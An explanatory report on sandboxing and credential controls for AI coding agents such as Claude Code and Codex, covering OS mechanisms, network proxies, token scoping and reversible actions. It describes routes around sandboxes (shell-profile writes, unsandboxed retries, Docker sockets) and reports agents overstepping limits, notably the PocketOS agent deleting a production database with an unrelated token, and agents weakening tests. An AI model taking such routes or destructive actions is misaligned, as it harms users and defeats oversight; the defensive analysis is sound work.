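Seatbelt is built into macOS, which enforces a profile, supplied by the harness, that lists what a process may do. A profile can cover file reads, file writes, network connections and messages to other applications. Claude Code's profile blocks Apple Events, which let one Mac program control another. Anthropic warns that if the profile allowed them, a sandboxed command could launch other applications outside the sandbox without prompting the user.

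On Linux, harnesses combine several sandboxing mechanisms. One is Bubblewrap, which Claude Code and Codex both use. It gives a process its own view of the file system, in which most of the disk can be read-only while the workspace stays writable. It can also cut the process off from the network. It does both with namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes a separate version of a system resource.

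Landlock is a kernel feature that lets a process restrict its own access to files and that of any process it starts later. The process still has the normal view of the disk, but the kernel blocks access to paths outside the permitted set. Newer versions can also restrict some network connections. Landlock works without namespaces, which some machines forbid. OpenAI has used bubblewrap for Codex's Linux sandbox since version 0.115, although `landlock` is still an alias for the command that tests the sandbox.

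Seccomp can block certain types of system calls, but it can't distinguish one file from another because the filter doesn't receive the file's path. It therefore supplements the other two. OpenAI adds a seccomp filter to bubblewrap by default. Anthropic offers an optional one that blocks Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. Through a socket, a sandboxed command can send requests to a program outside the sandbox, which may carry them out. Docker, which runs containers, accepts instructions this way and can control the whole machine, so a sandboxed command that can reach Docker's socket effectively can too.

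### One test command, three writes

Suppose that `npm test` runs a script with these three lines:

```sh
echo "42 passed" > results.txt
echo "debug log" > "$TMPDIR/test.log"
echo "alias t='npm test'" >> ~/.bashrc
```

The first line saves the result in the project, and the second writes a log to the directory for temporary files. The third adds a shortcut to the user's shell profile, a file of commands that the shell runs whenever the user opens a terminal. Nobody asked for the shortcut. With Claude Code's sandbox on, under Linux and with default settings, the three writes go as follows:

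| Write | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `results.txt` | Succeeds | Commands can write to the working directory and everything below it. |
| `$TMPDIR/test.log` | Succeeds | The harness points `$TMPDIR` to a temporary directory that it keeps writable. |
| `~/.bashrc` | Fails with "Read-only file system" | The file is outside the writable directories. |

Codex would give the same three results, since its workspace includes temporary directories such as `/tmp`. Blocking writes to the profile is important even though this shortcut is harmless, because anything in that file runs outside the sandbox, with the user's full access, the next time the user opens a terminal. A command that could write there could leave instructions that get around the sandbox.

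Because the last line of the script failed, `npm test` reports a failure even though all 42 tests passed. The agent reads the error and may remove that line or ask to run the command again outside the sandbox. If the user agrees to the rerun, the whole script runs with the user's full access, including any other lines the sandbox had been restricting.

Commands inside and outside the sandbox use different directories for `$TMPDIR`, so an unsandboxed command may not find a log that a sandboxed one has just written. Anthropic recommends passing such files through the working directory.

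### The 84% fall in prompts

In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands start without a prompt, so the first run of that script needs no approval. When Anthropic launched the sandbox in October 2025, it reported an 84% fall in prompts in internal use. At that rate, a developer who had answered 50 prompts a day would answer eight.

Anthropic didn't explain how it measured the 84% reduction in prompts. It didn't report how many employees or sessions the figure covered, what work the employees were doing, or whether they had already written allow rules. A large reduction is plausible because Claude Code at that time asked for permission before nearly every command. A developer with a long list of allow rules would already have seen fewer prompts, so the sandbox would have removed fewer. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox reduced prompts "safely", but it didn't report how many harmful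 actions occurred with and without the sandbox, so the figure measures only convenience.

### Windows

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Users had to approve nearly every command, even reads, or let everything run unrestricted. He considered three existing Windows features and rejected them all. AppContainer isolates applications whose needs are known in advance, while a coding agent may run git, Python and any number of build tools. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have separated the agent from the user's own files and tools, and it isn't available on Home editions. Integrity labels could have made the workspace writable for Codex, but also for every other low-trust program on the computer.

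The design he arrived at gives the sandbox its own identity in the Windows permission system. Each command runs with a restricted token; Windows uses tokens to identify who a process is acting for. A write succeeds only if both the account running the command and at least one identity on the token's restricted list have permission. Codex grants its sandbox identity write access to the workspace but denies it access to a few protected folders there.

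The restricted list also has to include Everyone, the Windows group that contains all users. Any folder that Everyone can write to therefore stays writable inside the sandbox. Codex warns users when it finds such folders, and OpenAI's *Windows* guide for Codex recommends tightening those folders' permissions.

Wiesen's first version could not reliably block network access, so the current one runs commands under separate user accounts that the Windows firewall can recognize. Creating those accounts requires an administrator's approval. Some companies don't allow this on their laptops, and Codex then falls back to the weaker design.

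Claude Code has no built-in sandbox for Windows, so it runs commands there unsandboxed. Users can get a sandbox by running Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows.

Microsoft is now building the missing layer itself. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in June, and IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* reports that the system became generally available on October 7, 2026. A developer lists the resources an agent needs, and MXC translates the list into controls for the chosen type of isolation. For ordinary processes, MXC uses Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux and AppContainer-based mechanisms on Windows. Wiesen had found AppContainer too narrow for an agent's varied tools, so compatibility may be the hardest part for Microsoft.

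MXC can also run an agent in a separate Windows session. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026), this keeps the agent away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices, which file restrictions alone don't cover. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) describes three settings that let administrators block unauthorized operations, block and record them, or only record them. The last setting is useful for finding out what an agent needs, but it provides no protection. Exame lists Codex and GitHub Copilot among the compatible products and Anthropic among the developers expected to follow.

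### Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

The sandboxes described so far restrict processes on the user's own system. Other sandboxes move the agent's work into a more separate environment. A container packages programs and files together and runs them apart from the rest of the machine, but on the same kernel. A user-space kernel, such as Google's gVisor, is an ordinary program that handles most of a container's system calls, so few reach the machine's kernel. A small virtual machine, or micro-VM, has its own complete kernel and shares only the hardware, under the control of a program called a hypervisor.

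| | Shared with the host | Start-up | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, installed programs and real project files | Little more than starting the command | Most of the user's tools work, but some need an exception. |
| Container | The kernel and any folders the user connects | Fast once somebody has built the image | The user has to reproduce the development environment. |
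| User-space kernel | The hardware and a small part of the kernel | An extra program has to start, and system calls are slower | Programs fail if they need calls it doesn't support. |
| Micro-VM | The hardware, through a hypervisor | A second kernel has to boot and needs its own memory | Most programs for that system work, but files and tools have to be brought in. |

Vendors have published few measurements of this overhead for agents. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that its process sandbox has minimal overhead and that some file operations may be slightly slower, but gives no figures. IlSoftware.it reports, also without figures, that Microsoft's experimental micro-VMs require more resources and management than process isolation. Rashidi's survey includes a measurement for a different kind of separation. IsolateGPT, which isolates an agent's third-party applications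 from one another, added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries its developers tested.

For work on a laptop, compatibility has mattered more than speed. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that many developers have customized their machines, that reproducing these setups in a container takes effort, and that some work depends on tools that run only on the host. Codex therefore sandboxes commands directly on the developer's machine. A cloud agent doesn't have to reproduce a developer's laptop, and OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex in containers.

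The choice of sandbox also affects what the agent can damage without escaping. A process sandbox protects the rest of the disk but lets the agent change the only copy of the project. A virtual machine can hold a separate copy, so if the agent ruins it, the user loses only the agent's work. That benefit disappears if the user shares the real project folder with the virtual machine, as people often do to avoid copying files back and forth.

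### Reads as well as writes

Both Codex and Claude Code restrict writes much more tightly than reads. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost anything the user can read. OpenAI's reason is that compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings outside the project, so limiting reads to the workspace would break many ordinary tasks. However, this also lets a command read files that contain passwords or access keys.

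Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so only the files that the user names are off limits. The following settings hide the whole home directory except for the project:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

The narrower path takes precedence, so the project stays readable. These lines belong in the project's own settings file, because in the user's personal settings the dot would refer to Claude Code's configuration directory and the project would become unreadable. That mistake is easy to notice, but nothing fails if the user forgets to protect a credential file.

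A command that can read a secret can do the most harm if it can also send it over the network, so Anthropic insists on combining file limits with network limits. Reading can still cause harm under network limits, because a command's output goes back to the model, and an agent could copy a key from a private file into project code that the user later publishes.

### Protected configuration files

Some files inside the workspace can control what happens outside the sandbox, such as the harness's own settings or hooks that git runs automatically. If a sandboxed command could edit those files, it could give a later command more access than it has itself.

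Claude Code therefore denies writes to its own settings, git's hooks and configuration, editor settings, and any shell profile in the working directory. Users can't exempt any of these paths individually. They can only turn off file isolation entirely, and a downloaded project can't do that for them. The protection sometimes blocks legitimate work, such as switching git branches when git has to replace a protected file.

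Codex makes the project's entire `.git` folder read-only, along with its own configuration folders. Git stores the history and the list of local branches in `.git`, so an agent in Codex's default sandbox can't delete a local branch without approval. Claude Code's sandbox would allow the deletion, since it protects only the hooks and configuration in that folder. Codex's stricter rule would have helped a user whose cleanup request was vague, but it also means that every commit needs approval.

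### Tools outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and any processes they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading, editing and fetching follow permission rules instead. If a user blocks reads of a file only in the sandbox settings, a shell command can't open it, but the agent's `Read` tool still can. Hooks also run outside the sandbox. Local MCP servers, which are helper programs that give an agent more tools, run outside it too and have the user's full access.

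Users can close this gap by running the entire harness inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. The harness, the helper programs and any credentials they need are then inside the boundary too. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container with Codex's own sandbox switched off, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

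Some commands, such as Docker, don't work in the sandbox. Users can list them as exceptions, which run with full access. Claude Code matches these exceptions against the text of the command, much as it does with allow rules. If one line contains both an excepted command and an ordinary one, the whole line stays in the sandbox.

A sandbox exception, like an allow rule for `npm test`, can cover more than the user intended. `docker compose` runs services defined in a file, and if that file is in the project, the agent can edit the definitions and then run the services without a sandbox.

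### When a command fails inside the sandbox

If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may propose running it again outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the user gets a prompt labeled as unsandboxed. In auto mode, the classifier allows or blocks the command. In bypass mode, the command runs without any check.

Allow rules that match a command also approve retrying it outside the sandbox, so they can remove the sandbox in Claude Code as they can in Codex. For example, with the earlier allowlist rule for `npm test`, the test script could fail in the sandbox at its third line, run again outside it without a prompt, and change the user's shell profile. Users can prevent this with an ask rule for unsandboxed commands, which takes precedence over the allow rule, or with a strict setting that disables such retries.

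The sandbox can also fail to start. Recent versions of Ubuntu Linux block the namespaces that bubblewrap needs until the user changes a system policy. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. This lets people keep working, but a sandbox that may be off is a poor basis for leaving an agent unattended. Companies that rely on the sandbox can set Claude Code to exit instead.

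### What restrictions cost the agent

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) measured how much worse coding agents perform in restricted environments. At each of three levels of restriction, the study ran 12 models three times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Each model worked in a fixed harness, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's.

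At the first level, the agent had full administrative rights (root), an open network and a writable disk. At the second, it lost only the administrative rights. The third and strictest level also limited internet access to a fixed list of 205 domains and removed the remaining ways of gaining privileges. The agent could still read files everywhere, but could write only to a small set of working and temporary directories. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they saw only ordinary errors when they hit one.

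At the strictest level, every model did worse and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase in cost, 16.0%, and its success rate fell by 18.0 points.

Part of that loss was unavoidable, because seven of the tasks required something the policy prohibits. The next table shows average outcomes on the other 82.

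| Outcome, share of runs | Full rights | No administrative rights | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Success fell by 5.6 points when the agents lost administrative rights, about three quarters of the total 7.4-point fall. The file and network limits, together with the further lockdown of privileges, lowered it by another 1.8 points. This is encouraging for sandboxes on a developer's laptop, where commands normally run without administrative rights anyway. The split is only approximate because a task that had already failed at the second level couldn't fail again because of the third.

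The file limits also visibly obstructed the fewest runs. Among 2,051 runs at the strictest level with complete records, 500 hit the network limits, 283 hit the privilege limits and 158 tried a file operation that the policy blocked.

The agents seldom gave up. To see what they did instead, Davidovich and colleagues ran two tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, each 100 times with full rights and 100 times at the strictest level. The strictest level left the success rate for building a compiler at 84% but nearly tripled the median cost. On the task that involved training an image classifier, success fell from 90% to 29% and the cost tripled. Nearly all the additional cost came from workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source when the agent couldn't install it.

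In a sandbox, an agent that keeps rewording a blocked command mostly uses up time and money. Rewording might get the command past a rule that checks its text, but it doesn't get it past the sandbox boundary.

Teams can partly predict which tasks agents will do worse on in a sandbox. Each task came with a reference solution. On the 50 tasks where that solution still worked under the strictest policy, the agents' success rate barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). On the 32 where it broke and the researchers had to write another, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A team could therefore run its usual build and test scripts in the sandbox before giving the work to an agent. If the scripts fail there, the agent will probably struggle too.

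Davidovich and colleagues caution that three runs per task are too few to rank the models, and that their study measured the overhead of the restrictions, not the security gained. The agents also worked alone. A developer could have approved an exception in a few seconds and spared the agent a resource-intensive workaround, but would have been interrupted.

### Harm inside the workspace

A sandbox permits any harm that stays within its limits. In the Overeager-Bench cleanup scenario, for example, a sandbox that let the agent work in the directory would also have let it delete the backup with the credentials. An agent can also delete the project's files, weaken its tests until they pass, or add a security flaw to the code. Making the workspace smaller reduces this kind of harm but can't eliminate it, because the write access an agent needs to edit code also lets it damage that code.

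Some of that damage can spread later. OpenAI points out that an agent could alter a tool installed inside the project folder, and the user's editor could then run that tool with full access. Git often ignores the folders where such tools are installed, so the change may not appear in the list of modified files. In principle, any code the agent writes carries a similar risk, because the sandbox restricts the code only while the agent is testing it, not when the user runs it later.

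### Dependence on settings and on the kernel

How much a sandbox protects depends on its settings. Exceptions usually have a good reason, such as a build tool that needs one more folder, but some folders are much riskier than others. If a command can write to a directory of programs that the user or the system runs, it can replace one of them with code that will then run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a project's settings file can also loosen the sandbox in some ways unless an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory. Anthropic says its sandbox reduces risk but does not provide complete isolation.

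Even a well-configured sandbox relies on the software that enforces it. Process sandboxes and containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a process escape. Containers also depend on the program that starts them. Rashidi confirmed a flaw, since repaired, in one such program, runc, which many agent sandboxes use. The flaw allowed a specially made container to reach the host's files. Virtual machines remove most of the dependence on the host's kernel but rely on the hypervisor instead. Rashidi also surveys research on sandbox escape, which has found that capable models can locate and exploit known kinds of weakness that researchers deliberately leave in containers.

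## Limits on network access and credentials

Sandboxed commands can read the user's passwords and access keys by default, so keeping those secrets on the machine depends largely on limiting network access.

### Why file and network limits need each other

If a sandbox only blocks file changes outside the workspace, a project's test script can still read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and upload them to any server. The script can also get around a sandbox that only limits network access to approved sites, by writing commands to the user's shell profile that later run with no network limits.

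Claude Code lets users turn off the file limits while keeping the network limits. Anthropic warns that a command can then rewrite Claude Code's settings or replace a program that the user runs later. An administrator can lock the list of permitted domains, but the lock applies only to commands inside the sandbox, so it wouldn't restrict the replacement program.

### One outbound request, step by step

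When an agent runs `npm install` in Claude Code's sandbox, the command cannot connect directly to `registry.npmjs.org` to download a library. It connects through a proxy, a program that runs on the user's machine outside the sandbox and makes connections on the command's behalf. Claude Code sets environment variables that direct npm to the proxy. On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no connection to the user's network. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks all connections except the one to the proxy.

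The proxy checks the hostname against a list of denied domains and a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. If the host is on the denied list, the proxy refuses the connection in every permission mode. If the host is on the allowed list, the proxy looks up its IP address and refuses names that lead only to local addresses, such as the user's own machine or the address where a cloud server gets its credentials. Otherwise, it forwards the request and npm downloads the library.

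If the host is on neither list, the command waits for a decision. In manual mode, the user gets a prompt and can allow the host for the session or permanently. A permanent approval also covers the agent's web-fetching tool, so a user who approves a site for one installation lets the agent fetch pages from it later. In auto mode, the agent lists the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews that list with the command. Approval lasts only while that command runs. In bypass mode, the proxy lets unlisted hosts through unless a strict allowlist is on, which blocks them in every mode.

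Some programs, including most database drivers, ignore the proxy settings. They try to connect directly and fail, even if the database host is on the allowed list. If the user exempts the command from the sandbox, a script that only needed to query one database gets access to the whole machine and the internet.

### Network off, allowlist, cached pages and open access

Codex blocks commands from accessing the network by default. Its cloud version has a setup phase, which can download software, followed by an agent phase that is normally offline. This works well if the project's libraries are known in advance. If the agent finds during its work that it needs another library, it has to do without it or get more access.

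A domain allowlist permits such downloads, but a complete list is hard to write. Agents in Davidovich and colleagues' study often hit the network limits despite a long list of permitted domains.

Codex's search tool normally returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of contacting the sites. Since a site receives no request, it can't collect data through one. OpenAI says cached results reduce exposure to prompt injection from live pages, but it still advises users to treat the results as untrusted, because a stored page can also contain planted instructions.

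Codex users can also give commands unrestricted network access by accident. One setting turns on network access, and a separate one starts the proxy that enforces domain rules. If a user turns on only the first, the domain rules aren't enforced.

| Setting | What commands can contact | Main remaining risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network off | Nothing | Damage to files the agent can change | Downloads and online tests fail. |
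| Domain allowlist | Permitted sites | Unwanted uploads to those sites, or harmful downloads from them | New sites cause prompts or failures. |
| Cached search, network off | Nothing, but the search tool returns stored pages | Planted instructions in stored pages | Pages may be out of date, and downloads still fail. |
| Open access | Any site | Uploads of anything the agent can read | No interruptions |

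### OpenAI's internal configuration

In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) published part of the configuration that it uses for its own staff. The network settings are short:

```toml
allowed_web_search_modes = ["cached"]

[experimental_network]
enabled = true
allow_local_binding = true
denied_domains = ["pastebin.com"]
allowed_domains = ["login.microsoftonline.com", "*.openai.com"]
```

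Individual users can't override them. Five requests would go as follows:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent searches the web | The tool returns results from OpenAI's index. |
| A command contacts `api.openai.com` | The proxy passes the request. |
| A command contacts `pastebin.com`, where anyone can post text | The proxy refuses. |
| A command contacts `pypi.org` for a Python library | The request needs approval, because the site is on neither list. |
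| A command contacts a test server on the same machine | The local-access setting allows it. |

OpenAI uses Auto-review for requests that cross the sandbox boundary, so a request for an unfamiliar site doesn't necessarily interrupt anyone. Without the entry that blocks `pastebin.com`, the site would still need approval, but an approver could allow it by mistake.

The local-access setting is looser than Codex's default. Anthropic warns about a similar setting in Claude Code for macOS, because it could let a sandboxed command act outside the sandbox through a local service that requires no password, such as a debugger.

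OpenAI also logs the proxy's decisions and uses the logs to see how often the network limits block a request or prompt for approval. It didn't publish those figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have stopped anything harmful or how much they interrupt its engineers. In September 2026, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had paused training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access.

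### What a domain check cannot tell

The proxy can normally read only the hostname, because the connection is encrypted. If a developer permits `github.com`, the proxy will let the agent download a library, push code to the company's private repository, or publish a project for anyone to read. Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad domain can create a way to send data out. The agent that tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site would have passed a domain check if the user had permitted that site for ordinary work.

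The program making the request supplies the hostname, so a malicious program may be able to disguise its real destination. For stronger protection, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. Such a proxy could distinguish an upload from a download and might recognize a password in the data, but it would have no record of whether the user wanted the upload.

Rashidi found only one paper about controlling outgoing traffic. It describes a firewall that limits the detail in outgoing messages to what the task requires. The firewall substantially reduced successful attacks in hundreds of simulations, but it was built for messages between agents. Judging how much of an upload the task requires would be harder with shell commands, which can send any file in any format.

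### The PocketOS deletion

Once a request reaches a remote service, the credential sent with it determines what the service allows. The sandbox on the user's machine does not affect this.

On April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway, a cloud hosting service. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

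Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports PocketOS founder Jer Crane's account of an agent that hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The agent looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent apparently assumed the deletion would affect only staging, a test version of the system, but the volume held the live data.

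Railway also reports, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's API accepted the token and carried out the deletion immediately, as it would have for any script. A change notice from Railway (2026) also describes a long-lived, account-wide token that the agent found on a developer's machine. Railway later recovered the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours.

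Crane says Railway never warned him that the token could delete volumes, and Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice of access level obvious. Their agreement about the token is more convincing because each side had reasons to emphasize the other's mistakes.

Press reports focused largely on the agent's written "confession", in which it said that it had guessed instead of checking. A model produces such an explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The agent also quoted an instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Even if the agent quoted it correctly, the instruction's wording didn't cover the deletion, which was a request to Railway, not a git command.

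Qu and colleagues cite the case as an overeager action. Nobody attacked the agent, and the token did grant the access it used. A file limit could have hidden the token only if somebody had known to protect that file. A network limit could have stopped the request, but a developer who uses an agent to manage services on Railway would probably have permitted Railway's domain.

### Narrow, short-lived and read-only tokens

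Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace, or a project, and the user can restrict a project token to a single environment, such as staging. With a staging-only token, Railway should have refused to delete a production volume.

However, Crane needed his token to manage web domains, presumably including the live service's. According to Abdelwahab, the three types of token differ in which part of the account they cover, not in which actions they allow. A token limited to the production environment might therefore still have been able to delete the database. Preventing that would require a token that covered domain settings but not storage. Railway also lets users grant an application detailed permissions through OAuth, a standard for delegating access, but it designed that option for third-party applications.

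A read-only token lets an agent inspect a service without changing it. It offers more protection than a rule that permits only read-only commands. OpenAI's internal rules allow `kubectl get`, which displays the state of a group of servers, to run outside the sandbox without approval. If the engineer's credential permits changes, the agent could still make them with another command. With a read-only token, the service rejects every change, whichever command the agent uses. The agent can still read sensitive data that the token covers.

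Short-lived tokens reduce the risk from credentials that remain on disk. The PocketOS agent found a token that Crane had created for another purpose, which would have been useless to the agent if it had expired. But expiry doesn't limit what an agent can do while the token is valid, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway's newer connection for agents issues short-lived tokens and stores none on disk. The user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach, and the agent can use only a fixed set of tools. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

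### Keeping the credential outside the sandbox

The simplest protection is to withhold credentials from the agent. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. Claude Code can hide credential files and environment variables from sandboxed commands if the user has listed them. But an agent that has to push code or query a service needs some way to log in.

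A proxy can hold the credential and add it to requests as they leave the sandbox. In Claude Code, for example, a user can mask a GitHub token and name `api.github.com` as the only site that may receive it. Sandboxed commands then receive a placeholder instead of the token. When a command sends a request to that site, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the token. If the command sends the placeholder anywhere else, the recipient gets a useless string.

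The proxy has to decrypt the request to replace the placeholder. If the user forgets to turn on decryption, GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects the login, so the mistake exposes nothing. Masking part of a file is easier to get wrong. If the user's pattern for finding the secret matches nothing, commands on Linux can by default read the real file.

Masking prevents theft of the token but not its misuse, because a command can still send the permitted site any request the token allows. If Crane's token had been masked and Railway's site had been permitted, the agent could still have deleted the volume.

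Claude Code's web version runs each session in a cloud sandbox that contains only a restricted credential for a git proxy. According to Anthropic, the proxy checks each git operation, including whether a push goes to the configured branch, before attaching the token that GitHub accepts. This check would probably have blocked the deletion of colleagues' branches in the branch-cleaning incident, even though the user's token allowed it. The drawback is that such a proxy has to interpret each operation, so every other service needs its own checks.

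Storing many users' credentials in one place also creates a valuable target. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an unrelated attack on Railway in October 2026. The intruder obtained and decrypted customers' stored variables in up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Customers often keep passwords and access keys in such variables. A proxy on one developer's laptop holds far fewer secrets, but it depends on that laptop being secure.

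### Withdrawing a permission when a subtask ends

Crane's token remained usable during a task that had nothing to do with web domains. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies a similar problem within a single task, where an agent keeps a permission after finishing the part of the work that required it. The paper's system, PORTICO, sits between the model and its tools and withdraws the permission once that part is done.

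In the main example, an agent adds a timeout option to `src/api.py` and has to make a related change in `src/serialization.py`. A written contract for the task gives the agent access to the first file and its test from the start. The agent can request the second file when it needs it, but the contract forbids access to some packaging notes.

| Event | PORTICO's response |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to read the packaging notes. | Refuses, because the contract forbids it. |
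| The agent requests access to `src/serialization.py`. | Issues temporary handles for reading and editing the file. |
| The agent reads and edits the file. | Permits both actions. |
| The tests pass. | Withdraws the handles. |
| The agent tries to use an old handle. | Refuses before anything changes. |

A handle is a reference that works only for a particular task, resource and type of access. The agent may remember the file's name, but it can't open the file without a valid handle. PORTICO permits an action α only if

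global_ok(α) ∧ phase_ok(α) ∧ (init(α) ∨ live(α))

The condition holds when no general prohibition applies, the action fits the current phase of the task, and either the initial permissions or a still-active grant covers the action. When the tests pass, live(α) becomes false for the serialization file, and so does the whole condition. The model can't extend or renew the grant by claiming it needs more time. PORTICO relies on trusted events, such as the result of a test it started itself.

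Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its subtask had ended, while the other version allowed all ten. This confirms that withdrawing permissions works as designed, but it doesn't show how often agents attempt such reuse in ordinary work or how often it causes harm.

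He also tested whether the options shown to the model matter. With a broader menu of possible actions and the same enforcement, PORTICO still blocked every forbidden action, but the number of blocked proposals rose from 67 to 84. Hiding unavailable actions may therefore reduce the agent's wasted attempts, though the comparison covered only four scenarios.

PORTICO's guarantees depend on every action passing through it and on correctly identifying what each action affects. Shell commands' effects are difficult to identify, so PORTICO refuses commands it can't classify or requires explicit approval for them. Somebody also has to write the contract, and PORTICO will block necessary work if it is too narrow or grant access the task doesn't need if it is too broad. Rashidi found no study that tested access controls such as PORTICO against sandboxes on the same benchmark, so how their protection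 compares is unknown.

Withdrawing a handle also doesn't cancel a token at a remote service. A copy left in a file that another program can read keeps working until the token expires or the service revokes it.

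## Reversible actions: checkpoints, staged changes and trial runs

An agent that is allowed to edit a project's files can also ruin them, however few credentials it has. These mistakes matter less if the user can undo them. Some systems also hold back a command's changes until someone has seen them.

### Restoration, compensation and no undo

Actions differ in how completely anyone can reverse them.

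| Degree | Example | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact restoration | The agent overwrites a settings file. | The user restores a saved copy that is identical to the original. |
| Compensation | The agent posts a message in a company's chat channel. | The user deletes the message, but colleagues may already have read it. |
| No undo | The agent sends an access key to an outside server. | The user can cancel the key, but whoever received it may already have used it. |

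Whether an action can be undone often depends on what somebody did beforehand. A user can restore a deleted file only if a copy exists. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has given customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives a rough idea of how often recovery succeeds. Of its 290 public reports, 207 describe actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the outcome was known, recovery was easy in 31% of cases, took substantial effort in 29%, and was partly or wholly impossible in 40%. Overwritten files made up 44% of the cases, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%, so a good copy could have reversed most of the damage. The figures probably overstate how often losses are permanent, because people have less reason to report a file they restored in seconds.

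### Acting first and checking afterwards

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for letting an agent act and having a person check the result. They argued that people can judge an outcome more easily than code that hasn't run yet. Their system, also called GoEX, is designed to keep each action reversible so that a bad outcome does little harm.

For web services, GoEx pairs an action with a call that reverses it. If the agent sends a Slack message, the reverse call deletes it. Developers can supply the pairs in advance, or a language model can write the reverse call. GoEx records whether each generated reversal worked so that it doesn't repeat a failure, but the first failure could still destroy the only copy of something. A reversal can also go wrong if its arguments are wrong. For example, a call that deletes messages may take the number to delete as an argument,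 and too high a number would remove other messages.

For databases, GoEx can use a transaction, which keeps changes provisional until somebody commits them. If the user rejects the changes, the database returns exactly to its earlier state. However, other users may have to wait while the transaction stays open. GoEx can avoid the wait by applying the change at once and asking the model for an operation that reverses it, but that operation can be wrong. For example, if an agent sets every customer's discount to 10% and the reversal sets them all to zero, customers who previously had a 5% discount would lose it.

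GoEx first tests a model-written reversal on a small mock database. The model also writes the test, so the same misunderstanding could cause errors in both. Patil and colleagues describe a design and don't report how often the reversals work.

The GoEx paper acknowledges that some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reliably undone. For these, GoEx limits the possible damage in advance, for example by letting the agent read mail but not send it. The paper also acknowledges that checking the result isn't always best. With an audit report, a reader may need to check how the work was done, because a wrong report can look just like a correct one.

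### What version control, checkpoints and snapshots save

Developers already have several ways to return to an earlier state, but each covers only part of what an agent can change.

| Method | What it saves | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version control (Git) | Files that the project tracks | When somebody commits | Uncommitted work, ignored files and everything outside the project |
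| Editor checkpoint | Files that the agent's editing tool is about to change | Before each edit | Remote systems and, often, changes made by shell commands |
| Copy-on-write snapshot | A directory tree or a whole disk | When the user or a program requests it | Running programs and remote systems |
| Staging file system | All the agent's file changes, kept apart from the originals | Until the user accepts or rejects them | Running programs, remote systems and secrets already read |

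Git works well for restoring recently committed source code. It can't restore ignored files, which often include large data files and files containing passwords, or files outside the project. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 42% of the cases involved harm outside the project, to system files, personal files or secrets. An agent can also delete the `.git` folder, and the history with it, unless a safeguard such as Codex's sandbox protects the folder.

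Editor checkpoints protect uncommitted work. The harness can copy a file before the agent edits it because the edit request includes the file's name. A request to run `python3 cleanup.py` doesn't list the files the script will change, so the harness can't determine which ones to copy. A user who relies on checkpoints may therefore be able to undo every edit the agent made directly but not a deletion by a script.

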